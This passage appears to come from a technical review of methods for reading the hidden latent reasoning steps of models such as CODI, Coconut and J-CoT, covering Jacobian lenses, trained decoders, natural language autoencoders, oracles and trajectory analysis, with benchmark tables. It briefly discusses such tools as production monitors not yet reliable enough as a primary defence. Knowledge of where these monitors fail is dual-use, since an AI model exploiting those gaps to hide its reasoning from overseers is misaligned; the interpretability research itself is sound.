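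Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which groups similar vectors at each layer, computes a Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. They report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens.

### Would it work on CODI or Coconut?

*J-Lens*, a LessWrong post, reports the failed replication on GPT-2. This is a reason for caution because much of the work on CODI and Coconut uses GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large production models and don't know whether smaller models have similarly readable concepts.

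The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens may depend as much on the base model as on its size. *Silent Dissent* (2026) compared how well the two lenses detect intermediate concepts in several models. In two Qwen models, the Jacobian lens found the concepts many layers before the logit lens did, while in a Gemma model it had little advantage. A Llama model fell in between. In one condition the Jacobian lens scored 0.52 and the logit lens 0.07, but in another neither found much before the last layers.

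A Jacobian lens for CODI could measure how a small change to a latent vector affects the later answer, either through the key-value cache or through the next latent step. Unlike the tuned lens, it wouldn't need a word prediction at the latent positions as a target.

Choosing the prompts would still be difficult, because ordinary text has no latent steps and arithmetic problems may be too similar for the averaging to work. If the model uses almost every 8 to calculate something else, the average may mix the 8 with what the model calculates from it. One could fit a lens on each kind of prompt, then compare both with the logit lens on templated problems. Swaps at the third and fifth latent vectors would show which lens best finds the directions the model uses.

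### Carrying readable coefficients from step to step

Another approach is to restrict what a latent step can pass on. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, replace the usual latent vector with a list of coefficients, one for each token in the vocabulary. Their main model is based on Qwen3-8B and works as follows:

1. Eight extra positions follow the question.
2. The model processes them up to layer 28.
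3. At layer 28, it approximates each position's vector as a weighted sum of Jacobian lens directions. The weights are the coefficients, and most of them are zero.
4. It turns the coefficients back into vectors at layer 12, adds them to the original vectors there and runs layers 13 to 28 again.
5. This repeats for up to eight cycles. The model then writes its answer, which can attend to the extra positions.

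To find the coefficients $a$ for a vector $h$, Wu and colleagues solve

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|h - Da\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|a\|_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\|a\|_2^2.$$

The columns of $D$ are the lens directions at that layer. The first term measures how much of $h$ the approximation misses, the second favours using few tokens and the third makes the solution more stable. In the team problem, the result could be a large coefficient for 8, a smaller one for "add" and zeros almost everywhere else.

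The table compares methods that start from the same trained model. The average covers eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

| Method | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Coconut | 81.8% | 45.0% |
| CODI | 83.1% | 46.5% |
| Coconut with SIM-CoT | 84.0% | 47.5% |
| J-CoT without extra training | 84.3% | 47.9% |
| J-CoT with extra training | 86.1% | 50.2% |

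J-CoT shows that a latent reasoning model can perform well while passing only token coefficients from one cycle to the next. But much of its performance doesn't depend on those coefficients. On a different set of four benchmarks, accuracy averaged 53.9% normally and 49.5% when the model couldn't read the coefficients back. The model can still attend to the question in every cycle, and its calculations within a cycle use full vectors.

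The label on a coefficient also doesn't prove what the coefficient represents. There are more lens directions than dimensions, so different combinations of tokens can approximate the same vector. A coefficient for 8 may appear because its direction reduces the approximation error, even if the model isn't using the number 8. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels need not be complete concepts, and their main experiments measure accuracy, not whether the labels are right. A direct test would replace the coefficient for 8 with one for 10 and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

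### Training a decoder alongside the model

SIM-CoT gives each step of latent reasoning a target. During training, a separate decoder has to turn each latent vector into the written step that the vector replaces. For Walt's problem, the decoder would have to produce 4×6=24 from one vector and 4+24=28 from the next. Coconut's usual training doesn't require this.

In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, adding SIM-CoT raised Coconut's GSM8K accuracy from 81.8% to 84.0%. This suggests that matching latent vectors to written steps can improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model follows the decoded steps.

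Training forces the steps to be decodable, so finding them afterwards is weak evidence that the model uses them. The decoder may also compute some of the steps itself. If a vector contains only 4 and 6, a capable decoder could still write 4×6=24. The decoder that Ouali and colleagues trained may have done this too, since it sometimes reached the right answer when the model didn't.

### Tools that answer in sentences

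Some tools describe a vector in ordinary language, which in principle lets them express relations that no single token can. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, has two parts. One writes a description of an internal vector, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

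Accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the vector, but not that every statement in the text is true. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods need much more compute than a lens and can confabulate, producing plausible statements with no basis in the vector.

A description of a CODI latent vector could also leave out the most important part, because the vectors seem to differ mainly in how far the model has got through the problem. A description such as "halfway through an arithmetic problem" might be enough to reconstruct much of a vector without mentioning the 16.

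Some early evidence suggests that these tools can read what a lens can't. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes splitting concept vectors into a part that Jacobian lens directions can express and the remainder, then adding each part to a model's internal state. When Viswanath added the remainder, the model denied noticing anything, but the autoencoder named the concept almost every time. This result is informal, and the concepts were deliberately inserted. A number that a model computed by itself is likely to be harder to identify.

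An oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. Someone could give it a latent vector from the team problem and ask, "What is the running total?" An oracle for CODI could be trained on the templated problems, where the correct intermediate values are known. But like any powerful probe, it might work out the total itself from traces of the question's numbers in the vector. It might also give the correct value when the model had calculated a different one.

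To check for this, a researcher could replace the vector with one that stands for 12 instead of 16 and ask the oracle the same question. A good oracle should now answer 12. The model's answer should also change from 24 to 20 if it uses the value. If only the oracle's answer changes, the oracle has read something that the model doesn't rely on.

Anthropic already uses tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Jack Lindsey writes in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that these tools are becoming the basis for monitors it runs in production. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

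### Following movement without reading content

Trajectory analysis makes no attempt to put vectors into words. It measures how they move from one latent step to the next, such as how far they travel, whether they change direction and when they settle. J-CoT uses a measure of this kind to decide when to stop:

$$r = \frac{\lVert A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}} \rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{new}} \rVert + \lVert A_{\text{old}} \rVert}$$

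$A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ contain all the coefficients before and after a cycle, and the double bars denote overall size. Wu and colleagues add a tiny number to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The model stops cycling once $r$ stays below 0.02 for two cycles in a row.

A low value shows that the coefficients have stopped changing much, but not what they represent. In the team problem, a model that settles on 10 could have the same curve as one that settles on 24. Similarly, the loss-sensitive directions that Aswal and colleagues found show which parts of a vector affect the answer, but not what those parts contain. Both can still help researchers choose where to look. If the vectors change sharply at the third step and then settle, for example, that step would be a good place to start patching.
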